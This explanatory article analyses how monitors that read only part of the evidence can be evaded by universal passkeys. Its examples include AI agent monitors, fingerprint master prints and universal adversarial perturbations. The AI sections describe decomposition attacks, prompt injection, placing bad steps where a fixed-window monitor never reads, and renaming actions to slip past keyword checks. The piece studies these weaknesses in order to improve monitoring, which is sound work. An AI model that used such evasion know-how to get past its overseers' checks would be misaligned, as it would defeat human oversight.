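# Monitors that check only part of an AI's output, and the inputs that pass most of their checks

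## What it means to check only part of the evidence

An AI monitor is a person, program or model that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and decides whether to pass or flag them. Some monitors look for people who misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. Others look for models that misbehave on their own, a practical worry now that companies run AI *agents*, which are models that use software tools to do long tasks by themselves. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

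A monitor rarely checks all the evidence available. It may read only the opening of a long document, a sample of an agent's actions, or an answer without the reasoning behind it. This saves effort and often works well enough for ordinary mistakes, but someone trying to get past the monitor may be able to use a *universal passkey*. This is one bad input, or one reusable change to bad inputs, that passes a large share of the checks it could be given. An older example from outside AI is the master fingerprint, which matches many people on sensors that read only part of a finger.

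### Why monitors leave evidence unread

The most obvious reason to check only part of the evidence is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Their cheaper tool is a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. It informed the monitoring that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. The probe scores every request, and a larger model reads the request only when the score falls in an uncertain middle band. In their tests this happened less than 10% of the time, and the pair still missed fewer attacks overall than the larger model did alone. But the larger model never sees a request that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

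OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar series of escalating checks on the company's internal traffic, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and finally human responders. New safety monitoring still adds about 20% to computing use, according to OpenAI's own figure, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

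Long tasks make the bill grow faster than the task. A monitor that reads each message once does work in proportion to the length of the record. A monitor that goes back over the whole history at every message does work that grows with the square of the length, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) show in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. For a hundred messages of equal length, that is 5,050 message-readings where the first monitor needs 100. (In practice the gap is smaller, since few monitors score every message.)

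Reading everything after the fact is also a large job. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack that a swarm of AI agents took part in. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that it had to delegate much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents".

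When a monitor runs also affects how much evidence it can check. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended. The monitor could therefore see a whole session, but too late to prevent some harms. Pramod and colleagues point out, for example, that data theft cannot be undone. To prevent such harms, a monitor has to judge a run before it finishes, without the evidence from later steps.

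Any reader can also take in only so much. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that an agent's activity can exceed people's capacity to follow it, and that the evidence for a single decision may be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. More text doesn't always help an AI monitor either. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Rauno Arike and others in which monitors often did better when they saw less.

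Privacy is also a reason to limit what a monitor sees. A monitor is a form of surveillance over users, as Pramod and colleagues state, and an operator that keeps its customers' data separate has good reason to show a monitor only one customer's session at a time.

There is also pressure to check more of the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, began monitoring whole trajectories, meaning the full course of a run.

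### Partial view and partial reliance

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three components: the view, the part of the record that the monitor receives; the cadence, the points at which it gives a verdict; and the scoring function, which turns what it has read into a level of suspicion. Either the view or the scoring can be at fault, and the two faults are easy to confuse because both let a bad input through.

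A monitor has a *partial view* when it never receives some of the evidence. The missing part may be a stretch of time or a whole kind of evidence. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) lists actions, activations and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) as things a monitor can look at. Many monitors get only one of these. A monitor has *partial reliance* when it receives all the evidence but its verdict depends on a few features. The simplest example is a filter that scans a full page for a list of forbidden words. A less obvious example is a probe that averages its score over a long text, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average.

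Pramod and colleagues isolated each fault in their experiments. To test the effect of a limited view, they used decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Two monitors rated the agent's current action, one seeing only the current message and the other the whole history. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs, the first caught 78% of the harmful runs and the second 94%.

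To test reliance, the researchers used prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. Two monitors received the full history. One judged the intent of the tasks in the conversation, and the other judged what the agent did. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The intent monitor scored 0.52 and the action monitor scored 0.985. The intent monitor did poorly because the harmless runs contained the same malicious text, which the agent had refused to follow. A monitor that reacts to alarming words can't distinguish these runs from the harmful ones, even if it reads the full history.

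Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts numbers on both faults at once. Xu's monitors read one customer's session with an assistant and had to say whether the assistant had leaked a value belonging to another customer. If the leaked delivery address looks like any other address, no reader of that one session can tell. If the "address" is a blood type, anyone can. Xu measures the difference by the *total variation distance* (TV) between clean and leaking sessions, a number from 0 to 1 saying how well the best possible test can tell two sources of data apart. No monitor that reads a single session, however clever, can have a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean sessions it passes) above

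½ + ½ × TV.

The gap between this ceiling and 100% is due to what the monitor cannot see. If a monitor scores below the ceiling, it has failed to use some of the evidence it could see. At a TV of 0, nine language models scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor could do. At a TV of 1, the models averaged 60.9%, while a check of about 20 lines of code scored 100%.

Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average in one comparison from 58.9% to 83.8%, but had no effect where the TV was 0. There, the monitor needed new evidence to get past the ceiling. Models stayed at 50.4% when Xu told them to imagine a second run of the request, with the other customer's data changed, and compare the two. They reached 90.0% when given a real second run and the same rule for comparing.

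### The average pass rate and the worst-case pass rate

Most of these figures describe ordinary inputs, or attacks that someone wrote in advance without studying the monitor, but a cheater does study it. A simple model describes this situation for fingerprints, image filters and audits.

Let *a* stand for whatever the cheater fixes in advance, and let *r* stand for everything that is left to chance: which person's stored print the fake one meets, which steps the monitor happens to read. Write pass(*a*, *r*) = 1 if the bad input gets through and 0 if it does not. For any one choice of *a*, the average of pass(*a*, *r*) over *r* is the probability that this choice succeeds. Two summaries of that probability matter:

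average pass rate = the average over *a* of [the average over *r* of pass(*a*, *r*)]

worst-case pass rate = the maximum over *a* of [the average over *r* of pass(*a*, *r*)]

The average pass rate is how often an ordinary bad input passes a randomly chosen check. The worst-case pass rate is how often the bad input most likely to pass does so. In both cases, the cheater commits to *a* before *r* is drawn at random. The cheater may know exactly how the monitor works, but doesn't know *r* in advance.

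The worst-case pass rate is at least as high as the average pass rate, and a low average does almost nothing to limit it. Suppose there are a million possible bad images, of which one passes every check and the rest pass none. The average pass rate is one in a million, but the worst-case rate is 100%. A tester who tries ten thousand of the images at random has about a 99% chance of missing the one that passes. In general, with N equally likely bad inputs, the worst-case rate can be as much as N times the average (up to 100%). For images or pages of text, N is so large that this limit is useless.

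This is why a good benchmark score is weaker evidence than it seems. Pramod and colleagues write that good performance on their own benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional abuses, but is no evidence of whether it is robust to a deliberate adversary.

### The wolf attack probability

Biometrics researchers were the first to define the worst-case rate formally. In their field, a *wolf* is an input that the system falsely accepts as a match for several people, and a template is the stored record of an enrolled person's finger. *Wolf Attack Probability* (Une, Otsuka and Imai, 2007) defines wolf attack probability as the maximum, over every input anyone could present, of the average chance of a match over all stored templates. This is the worst-case pass rate with the input as *a* and the template as *r*. The attacker in this definition has complete information about the matching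 algorithm but none about the victim.

The usual measure in biometrics, the false match rate (sometimes called the false acceptance rate), averages over both input samples and stored templates. Those samples all come from humans, but a wolf, an input that falsely matches many people's templates, can be an artificial object unlike any human finger. The average may therefore exclude the best attack.

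Une and colleagues' first example is a fingerprint matcher that compares minutiae, small features of the ridges that each have a position and a direction. The matcher allows 400 positions and four directions, a template has 40 minutiae, and an input passes if at least 25 of them agree. An earlier estimate put the chance that a random forgery passes at about 2⁻⁸⁰, assuming that the forgery also has 40 minutiae. Une and colleagues dropped that assumption. A forgery with a minutia in all 400 positions always matches on position and can fail only on direction, so its chance of passing is about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If the threshold is ten agreements, the chance rises to more than half. The matcher counts agreements and ignores the forgery's surplus minutiae, which makes it a very pure case of partial reliance. The earlier estimators had a fair reply, that a system could reject such an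 absurd print outright, but the security would then come from that extra rule and not from the matcher.

The second example, a finger-vein matcher, is worse. It labels each point of an image as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image that is ambiguous everywhere has no mismatches with any template, so its pass rate is 100% at every threshold.

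That proof covered only the matching algorithm, not the camera or the software that extracts the veins, so it left open whether such an input could exist physically. In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*, Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues built one from rubber plates, a plastic sheet and a printed transparency. Noise partly degraded it, making some points come out as vein or background. The object still matched 51.6% of 280 images of human fingers at a threshold where the system wrongly accepted 1.6% of impostors and wrongly rejected the same share of genuine users.

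A matcher can set a stricter threshold for inputs that resemble too many people. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2013) report in *A Theoretical Framework for Constructing Matching Algorithms Secure against Wolf Attack* that this lowers the wolf attack probability almost to the false match rate, if the designer can perfectly estimate how each input scores against the population. That condition is hard to meet, but the result shows that a large gap between the two rates is a property of particular designs.

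### Two kinds of universality

A wolf is one bad item that passes many different checks, so *r* is the check. A reusable change can also be universal, if it gets many different bad contents past the same monitor. In that case *a* is the change, such as a faint pattern laid over a picture or a set form of words wrapped around a request, and *r* is the content. One example is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

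The same formula applies to wolves and reusable changes, but the consequences differ. A wolf lets someone get one input past many checks, while a reusable change lets them get almost any content past one monitor, including content that nobody has written yet. The defences probably differ too. Replacing the monitor may well defeat a reusable change that exploits a quirk of the old one, but replacing templates does nothing against a wolf, because a wolf is by definition an input that matches many templates.

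### A ten-step log

In this example, an agent produces a log of ten steps, and the monitor has time to check only three. We assume that it detects every bad step it checks.

Suppose first that the monitor always reads steps one to three. A cheater who knows this can put the bad step anywhere from the fourth on, and the monitor will never catch it. It would also miss five bad steps placed there, since it leaves seven steps unread.

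Now suppose that the monitor picks three of the ten steps at random after the log is complete. There are 120 possible picks. The monitor misses a single bad step in 84 of them (70%) and misses all of five bad steps in only 10 (about 8%), wherever the cheater puts them.

| What the monitor reads | One bad step: average | One bad step: worst case | Five bad steps: average | Five bad steps: worst case |
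|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first three steps | 70% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Three steps at random | 70% | 70% | 8% | 8% |

The table's averages are for bad steps in random places, and they are identical for the two monitors, so anyone who tested them on careless agents would conclude that they were equally good. Both read 30% of the log, but only the first has a passkey. Randomness prevents a passkey only while the random choice stays secret. A cheater who learns the three numbers in advance can again evade the monitor 100% of the time. Randomness also does little to catch a single bad step, which is serious if one step is enough to do the damage.

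The example assumes that the monitor recognises any bad step it reads. If it instead recognises file deletion only by the word "delete", an agent that deletes files under another name will pass whichever three steps the monitor draws, and would pass even if the monitor read all ten. Reading steps at random partly fixes a partial view, where the monitor reads only some of the steps, but it doesn't fix partial reliance, where the monitor judges a step by only some of its features. It remains to be seen whether, in real monitors, all partial checking creates passkeys or only some kinds do.

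## Partial fingerprints and the prints that match many people

A phone's fingerprint sensor is usually smaller than a fingertip, so each touch captures only part of the finger, and rarely the same part twice. The phone often stores several partial impressions of a finger when the owner registers it, so that at least one will match later, as Roy, Memon and Ross explain in *MasterPrint* (2017). Many phones also accept several fingers. Because any part of any registered finger may touch the sensor, the phone compares each new print with every stored impression and unlocks if any one matches.

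This *any-match rule* is hard to avoid because the stored impressions cover different parts of the finger, so even the owner's print may fail to match many of them. But the rule also means that most of the evidence against a stranger has no effect. If eleven stored impressions clearly differ from the new print and a twelfth happens to resemble it, the phone unlocks. The small sensor captures only part of the finger, and the verdict then depends only on the best of a dozen scores.

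### The arithmetic of the any-match rule

Suppose that a stranger's print matches a single stored impression with probability *f*, the false match rate, and that the phone stores *k* impressions. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With 12 impressions, a false match rate of 0.1% becomes about 1.2%, and a rate of 1% becomes about 11%. Extra fingers and extra attempts with different prints add comparisons. Five attempts against 12 impressions make 60 comparisons, so at a rate of 0.1% a stranger has about a 5.8% chance of matching.

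The comparisons are not actually independent. A print that matches one impression of a finger is more likely to match another impression of it, so false matches fall on fewer people and the true figure for an ordinary print is lower. It can't exceed *k* × *f*, however dependent the comparisons are.

Apple's own figures follow the same pattern. *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Touch ID, the company's fingerprint system, at less than 1 in 50,000. With five registered fingerprints, the chance rises to as much as 1 in 10,000.

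### Master prints

Roy, Memon and Ross wanted to know whether some prints match far more people than an ordinary stranger's print does. They defined a *master print* as one that matches at least 4% of the other prints in a random batch. Memon compared master prints to the PIN 1234, which is correct about 4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, the university's account of the work. The researchers compared 8,200 partial prints using commercial software and found an average of 92 master prints per batch of 800. In a sample of 800 full prints, they found one.

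A master print is a universal passkey, and the share of people that the best possible one matches is the wolf attack probability.

The researchers then allowed five attempts per person, each with a different master print, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The attack matched 26.46% of people in a dataset with 12 impressions per finger, taken with a capacitive sensor (the electrical kind that phones use). It matched 65.20% in a dataset with about 80 impressions per finger, which the researchers had cropped from optical scans of whole prints. Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes these results from the paper.

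The larger figure, which made headlines, is the less informative of the two. Five attempts against 80 impressions make 400 comparisons, and 400 independent comparisons, each with a 0.1% chance of a false match, would produce at least one match 33% of the time. The true figure for ordinary prints is probably well below that, because the crops overlapped. For the 12-impression set, chance accounts for at most 6%, so the 26% there is a better measure of the master prints themselves. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2019), in *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation*, also attribute the gap between the datasets to how the optical prints were cropped.

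In the capacitive set, a single master print matched 1.4% of the stored impressions, 14 times the ordinary rate. That increase reflects the quality of the print. The any-match rule added to it, because each person had 12 impressions and matching any one was enough. The print therefore matched 10.6% of the people, more than seven times the share of impressions it matched.

Roy stressed that these were simulations. The software compared digital records with each other, and nobody pressed a fake finger onto a phone. Memon added that the results apply to matchers that compare minutiae (the small ridge features), which a given manufacturer may or may not use.

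### DeepMasterPrints

The artificial prints in that first study were only lists of minutiae. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) made complete images, which someone could in principle transfer to a physical object. They trained a neural network to generate pictures of fingerprints, then ran an automated search for pictures that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, accepted as many different people. The search used half of a dataset containing 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, and the test used the other half.

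At a false match rate of 0.1%, a single image matched 22.5% of the 360 people in the test half, about 19 times the 1.2% expected from independent chance matches. At a rate of 1%, a single image matched 76.7%, about 7 times the expected 11%. At the strictest setting, 0.01%, a single image matched 1.1% (four people), compared with an expected 0.12%.

Of these settings, Bontrager and colleagues regard 1% as too loose for any likely system, 0.1% as realistic, and 0.01% as too inconvenient for genuine users. Phone makers claim to be much stricter. Apple's 1 in 50,000 is 0.002%, and Identity Week's *Google details Android fingerprinting requirements* gives the same figure as the maximum Google allowed for Android devices. Apple's figure also covers a whole registered finger, while the rates in these experiments apply to each stored impression, so even the 0.01% setting could let an ordinary stranger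 match up to 0.12% of people, about 60 times Apple's figure. The 23% and 77% are therefore not estimates of how many phones such a print would open, and no one outside the companies can make that estimate without knowing how their matchers work.

Apple's figure is an average over random people. Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* also states that there is "no such thing as an easily guessable fingerprint pattern", but that is a claim about the worst case, which an average can't support.

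### Other matchers and stricter settings

A cheater may not have a copy of the matcher to practise on. Bontrager and colleagues therefore tried their prints on Bozorth3, an older open-source matcher, and Innovatrics, a commercial one, neither of which they had used in the search. One print came from a network trained on inked fingerprints and the other from a network trained on capacitive images. The table gives the share of the 360 people that each print matched, next to the share expected from 12 independent comparisons. For VeriFinger, the researchers optimised a separate print for each setting.

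| Matcher | False match rate | Luck, 12 comparisons | Print from inked images | Print from capacitive images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger (used in the search) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| VeriFinger (used in the search) | 1% | 11.4% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Bozorth3 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Bozorth3 | 1% | 11.4% | 89.7% | 31.4% |
| Innovatrics | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Innovatrics | 1% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 25.3% |

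Bontrager and colleagues describe their prints as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3. For the capacitive print, that holds only if the average fingerprint gets a single comparison. When both get 12 comparisons, the capacitive print is two to three times better. The inked print did very well on Bozorth3 but no better than chance on Innovatrics.

The researchers suggest that the capacitive print may have captured patterns that aren't specific to any one matcher. The results fit a weaker version of this claim, because the print kept some advantage everywhere but lost most of its power at 0.1% when the matcher changed. Much of that power probably came from quirks of VeriFinger.

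Software updates did not remove the weakness. Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, built new prints against VeriFinger 12.0, three major versions later. A single print matched 17.9% of unseen people at 0.1% and about 1% at 0.01%. They also built sets of ten prints, each meant to match people the others missed. These sets matched 33% to 41% of people at 0.1% and about 2.5% at 0.01%. Ten prints generated without this search matched 6.75% at 0.1%, so repeated tries alone don't explain the result. However, an iPhone allows only five tries before it requires the passcode, half the number needed to try a full set.

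A strict threshold may not be enough. In *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates* (Roy, Memon and colleagues, 2018), five artificial prints matched 17.5% of fingers at the 0.01% setting, where chance would give at most 0.6%. Those prints were lists of minutiae, which are further from a usable fake finger than an image is, and they were tested on an older version of VeriFinger. The researchers' earlier search method matched only 4.7% in the same test, so a low success rate may reflect a weak search as much as a strong matcher.

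### Why some prints match so many people

A partial fingerprint contains fewer minutiae than a full one, so two people's prints have fewer points on which they can differ. This is the simplest explanation for why there were 92 master prints among the partial prints and one among the full prints.

The any-match rule weakens security even when sensors read full fingerprints. *Dictionary Attacks on Biometrics Systems*, a set of talk slides by Memon, reports tests of artificial master prints against full fingerprints at a rate of 0.1%. The master prints matched 2.8% of fingers when the system stored one impression of each finger, and 10.0% when it stored eight. Bontrager and colleagues call the any-match rule "the fundamental weakness" behind the attack.

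Different people's fingerprints also have much in common. The minutiae of the 2017 master prints clustered near the upper delta, a point where ridges running in different directions meet. Earlier research had found that minutiae there distinguish people poorly. The artificial prints of 2018 had more of their minutiae near the core, the centre of the pattern. Almost every partial print in the capacitive dataset included the core, so the search had placed features in the area checked most often, where they were most likely to match.

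Whole fingerprints fall into a few broad types, mainly loops and whorls, and prints of the same type have a similar ridge flow. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *PrintListener* that 8% of the complete prints in a mixed collection met the 4% threshold for a master print. When they compared prints only with others of the same type, the share was 14% for right loops, 18% for whorls and 25% for left loops. A cheater who knows the victim's type therefore has a better chance of a match. (The 8% is far above the one in 800 that Roy, Memon and Ross found among full prints, so such counts must depend heavily on the dataset, the matcher and its threshold.) Partial prints were again more vulnerable. Master prints tailored to a type matched up to 27.9% of partial prints and 9.3% of complete ones within five attempts, at a false match rate of 0.01%.

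Typical features seem to increase false matches even without a search. Bontrager and colleagues found that the random output of their image generator had twice the false match rate of real fingerprints. They attribute this to the network reproducing common features more often than they occur in real prints.

### Remedies and their cost

Storing fewer impressions of each finger may make a phone harder to unlock with master prints. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) tested this in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, using a method that keeps impressions that represent the finger well but match poorly with a bank of known master prints. On the optical dataset, where each finger had about 415 overlapping partial impressions, the method usually kept four to seven. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the success rate of five master prints fell from 32% to 6%. Keeping the same number of impressions at random lowered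 it to 12%, so most of the benefit came from storing fewer impressions and the rest from choosing them well.

Storing fewer impressions makes the system more likely to reject the owner, because a genuine finger also has fewer chances to match. Storing every impression gave the fewest false rejections. Among the smaller sets, the chosen impressions again did better than random ones. According to the paper's summary, they wrongly rejected 23% of genuine attempts, compared with 28% for random ones.

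A stricter matcher has a similar drawback. Joshi and colleagues built one that requires exact agreement on the distances and ridge counts around each minutia. It eliminated master prints from their test, and no print matched more than three people, including its owner. But it also wrongly rejected about 35% of prints and identified the right person only about 60% of the time, which few phone owners would tolerate.

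A better option is to gather more evidence from each touch. Ross argued that as sensors shrink, their resolution must improve so that they capture additional features. Apple's Touch ID already reads small sections of the finger in high resolution and examines variations in the ridges caused by pores and edges. None of these experiments tested whether that is enough to prevent master prints. The NYU researchers also recommended a second factor, such as a PIN, which a master print does not help an attacker guess.

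Limiting attempts also helps. Apple requires a passcode after five failures, and the Android rules called for a wait of at least 30 seconds after five. These limits stop a thief from trying a long list of prints, but they do little against a single print with a high chance of working on the first try.

### From one phone to a large database

The any-match rule also applies, on a larger scale, to systems that search a whole database. A stranger needs to resemble only one of the enrolled people, so the number of users *N* takes the place of the number of stored impressions. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, 2023) used false match rates to estimate how many users a database can safely hold, and *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) develops the calculation. If false matches are independent, one guess matches at least one user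 with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, where *f* is the false match rate, and the median number of guesses before a success is roughly 0.69 / (*N* × *f*). At a false match rate of one in a million, that is about 69,000 guesses for ten users and about 690 for a thousand. With a million users, the first guess is more likely than not to succeed.

Enrolled people can also match each other by accident. A database of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the risk grows with the square of its size, as in the birthday problem. If the false match rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one false match between two users reaches 50% at about 1,180 people. (Durbet and colleagues write "one hundred", but their formula gives 1,180.) For a billion people, the rate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸ to keep the chance near 50%. Durbet and colleagues put the lowest known rates at around 10⁻⁹.

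These limits are probably too generous where a master print exists. Durbet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed guesses and that each guess has only the average chance of matching. A print that matches 1% of people, like the single images at the 0.01% setting, would match at least one person in a database of 100 random people about 63% of the time. For an ordinary print at that setting, with 12 impressions stored per person, the chance is at most 12%.

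## One small change that misleads an image classifier on most pictures

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, receive every pixel, yet a single small change can mislead them on most pictures. Reusable tricks can therefore work even when no input is missing, so the fact that a phone's sensor misses most of the finger may not fully explain why master prints work.

Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny alteration, often invisible to people, can make a neural network misclassify a picture. They call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. An attacker usually computes a new alteration for each picture, and so needs the picture in advance. A *universal perturbation* avoids this because it is one small, fixed change that makes a classifier err on most pictures that contain it. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox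 and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

### Two conditions

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the idea its name and definition. Let *k*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives to a picture *x*. A change *v* is universal if

1. ‖*v*‖ ≤ ξ, and
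2. P(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of the change to ξ. The second requires the change to alter the label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of pictures, or 80% when δ = 0.2. The fraction of pictures whose label it does alter is its *fooling rate*.

The highest fooling rate within the size limit is the worst-case pass rate for a reusable change. An attacker who tailors the change sees each picture first, so the maximum and the average swap places:

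universal attack = the maximum over changes of [the average error over pictures]

tailored attack = the average over pictures of [the maximum error over changes]

Mummadi and colleagues show that a single universal perturbation can't fool a classifier on more images than perturbations made for each image, if the size limit is the same. An attacker restricted to a universal perturbation is therefore weaker, which gives the defender some hope.

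### The 2016 experiment

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds *v* by going through a set of practice pictures one at a time. If *v* doesn't already change a picture's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition to *v* that would, adds it, and trims *v* back to the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until *v* changes the labels of enough pictures.

The researchers tried this on six networks that sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 10, which is hard to see. They used 10,000 pictures to find the change and tested it on 50,000 others.

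| Network | Fooling rate of its own perturbation | Fooling rate of the perturbation made for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |

Judging by the last column, replacing the monitor may not be enough to stop a reusable change. The perturbation made for VGG-19 transferred better than most, but even the worst pairing in the experiment had a fooling rate of 39%.

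The attack also needed little data. With 500 practice pictures, fewer than one per category, it still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures.

Random noise fooled the classifier far less often. The researchers gave both kinds of change a length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical picture. On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 85%, compared with 10% for random noise. Noise had to be about ten times as long to fool the network on most pictures. A tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that the classifier was fairly robust.

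A fooling rate includes pictures whose label changes from wrong to right, so Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), measured accuracy instead. They also found a stronger attack, which adjusts the change by gradient steps to increase the classifier's average error and caps how much any one picture can count. Without the cap, the search can raise the average by making the classifier extremely wrong on a few pictures. On the Inception-V1 network, the 2016 algorithm lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 40.7%. The new attack lowered it to 19.8% with the same practice pictures, in about a twentieth of the time. The 2016 results therefore understated the worst case, as the early master prints did.

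### Why one direction works for so many pictures

A picture with *d* pixel values is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, *d* is about 150,000. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. To change the label, an attacker has to move the point across a boundary into a region with a different label.

The shortest way out of a picture's region meets the boundary at a right angle. Only a small part of random noise points in that direction, so the noise has to be about √*d* times as long, a factor of nearly 400 here. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the necessary length of random noise at about 20,000, so the shortest way out must be around 50. The universal perturbation, at 2,000, lies between the two.

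A single change can do much better than noise only if the shortest ways out for different pictures point in related directions. The researchers tested whether they do by collecting the shortest ways out for many pictures, scaling them to the same length, and computing the singular values of the collection. Singular values measure how much a set of arrows extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fall slowly for arrows that point at random, because such arrows favor no direction, but they fell quickly for CaffeNet, so most of its arrows lay close to a *subspace* with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

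They then drew a random change of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for ordinary noise. Ordinary noise spreads its length over all 150,000 dimensions, so only about 50 of its 2,000 units would fall within any particular 100 of them. The gap from 38% to 85% arises partly because the algorithm chooses a good direction within the subspace.

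But shared directions are not the full explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, first assumed that the boundary near each picture is flat. If the shortest ways out all lie in a subspace of *m* dimensions, they proved, there is a change no longer than

√(*e* × *m*) / δ

times the shortest way out that works on a share 1 − δ of pictures, if the attacker may either add or subtract it. (Here *e* is about 2.718.) For deep networks, *m* is typically larger than the number of categories. With *m* = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives about 260, not much better than random noise. The real perturbation needed only about 40.

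The missing ingredient is curvature. In certain directions, the boundary bends around the picture like the side of a bowl, so a sideways move reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat wall. If the boundary bends this way for most pictures along the same *m* directions, with curvature of at least κ, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

1/(κ√*m*) + 1/√κ,

again in multiples of the shortest way out. The stronger the curvature, the smaller the change.

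The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network, using small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. They used 100 pictures to find the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Changes drawn at random from those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of pictures it had not seen, about as many as the 2016 algorithm did using at least 2,000 pictures. This is strong evidence for the theory, which predicted that changes made this way would fool the network. Different networks also shared some of the curved directions, which would explain why changes made to fool one network can also fool others.

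These directions may be hard to remove without harming the classifier. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) builds on the same geometry, and Mummadi and colleagues cite it as evidence that the vulnerable directions coincide with ones the network depends on to classify ordinary pictures correctly.

### How far this resembles a partial view

These results show that a monitor can receive all the evidence and still be misled in most cases by one small change. The classifier resembles a monitor with a partial view in that a few of the 150,000 directions in which a picture can change have an outsized effect on its verdict. The damage inside the network is concentrated too. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) added a universal perturbation to 1,000 pictures, which lowered CaffeNet's accuracy from 58%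 to 10%. When they cancelled its effect on the most vulnerable half of the filters in the first layer, accuracy returned to 56%.

But unlike a monitor with a partial view, which fails to respond to something important, this classifier responds too strongly to something that should not matter. This is still a form of partial reliance, but a more complex one than a keyword filter's.

Training can't make up for evidence that a monitor never sees, but a universal perturbation is spread over pixels that the classifier does read, so a better classifier could notice or ignore it. Showing the classifier more is not an obvious fix. Some defences even do the opposite, classifying many partial views of a picture and choosing the label by majority vote.

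The fooling rates do not translate directly into pass rates for a monitor. In ImageNet, any new label counts as fooling the classifier, even if one breed of dog becomes another, while a cheater needs to turn "flag" into "pass". That could be harder or easier. If a monitor has a flat boundary between its two verdicts, a fixed change moves every picture the same way relative to that boundary, so it can fool the monitor on at most half of a balanced test set, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note for classifiers of this kind. If the pictures that cross the boundary are the bad ones, a fooling rate of 50% means that every bad picture passes.

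### Detecting the change and training against it

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first tried to defend VGG-F by retraining it on pictures that carried one of ten universal perturbations. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%, but a second round of retraining raised it to 80.0%. The network had learned to resist those ten patterns, but the same subspace contained many others.

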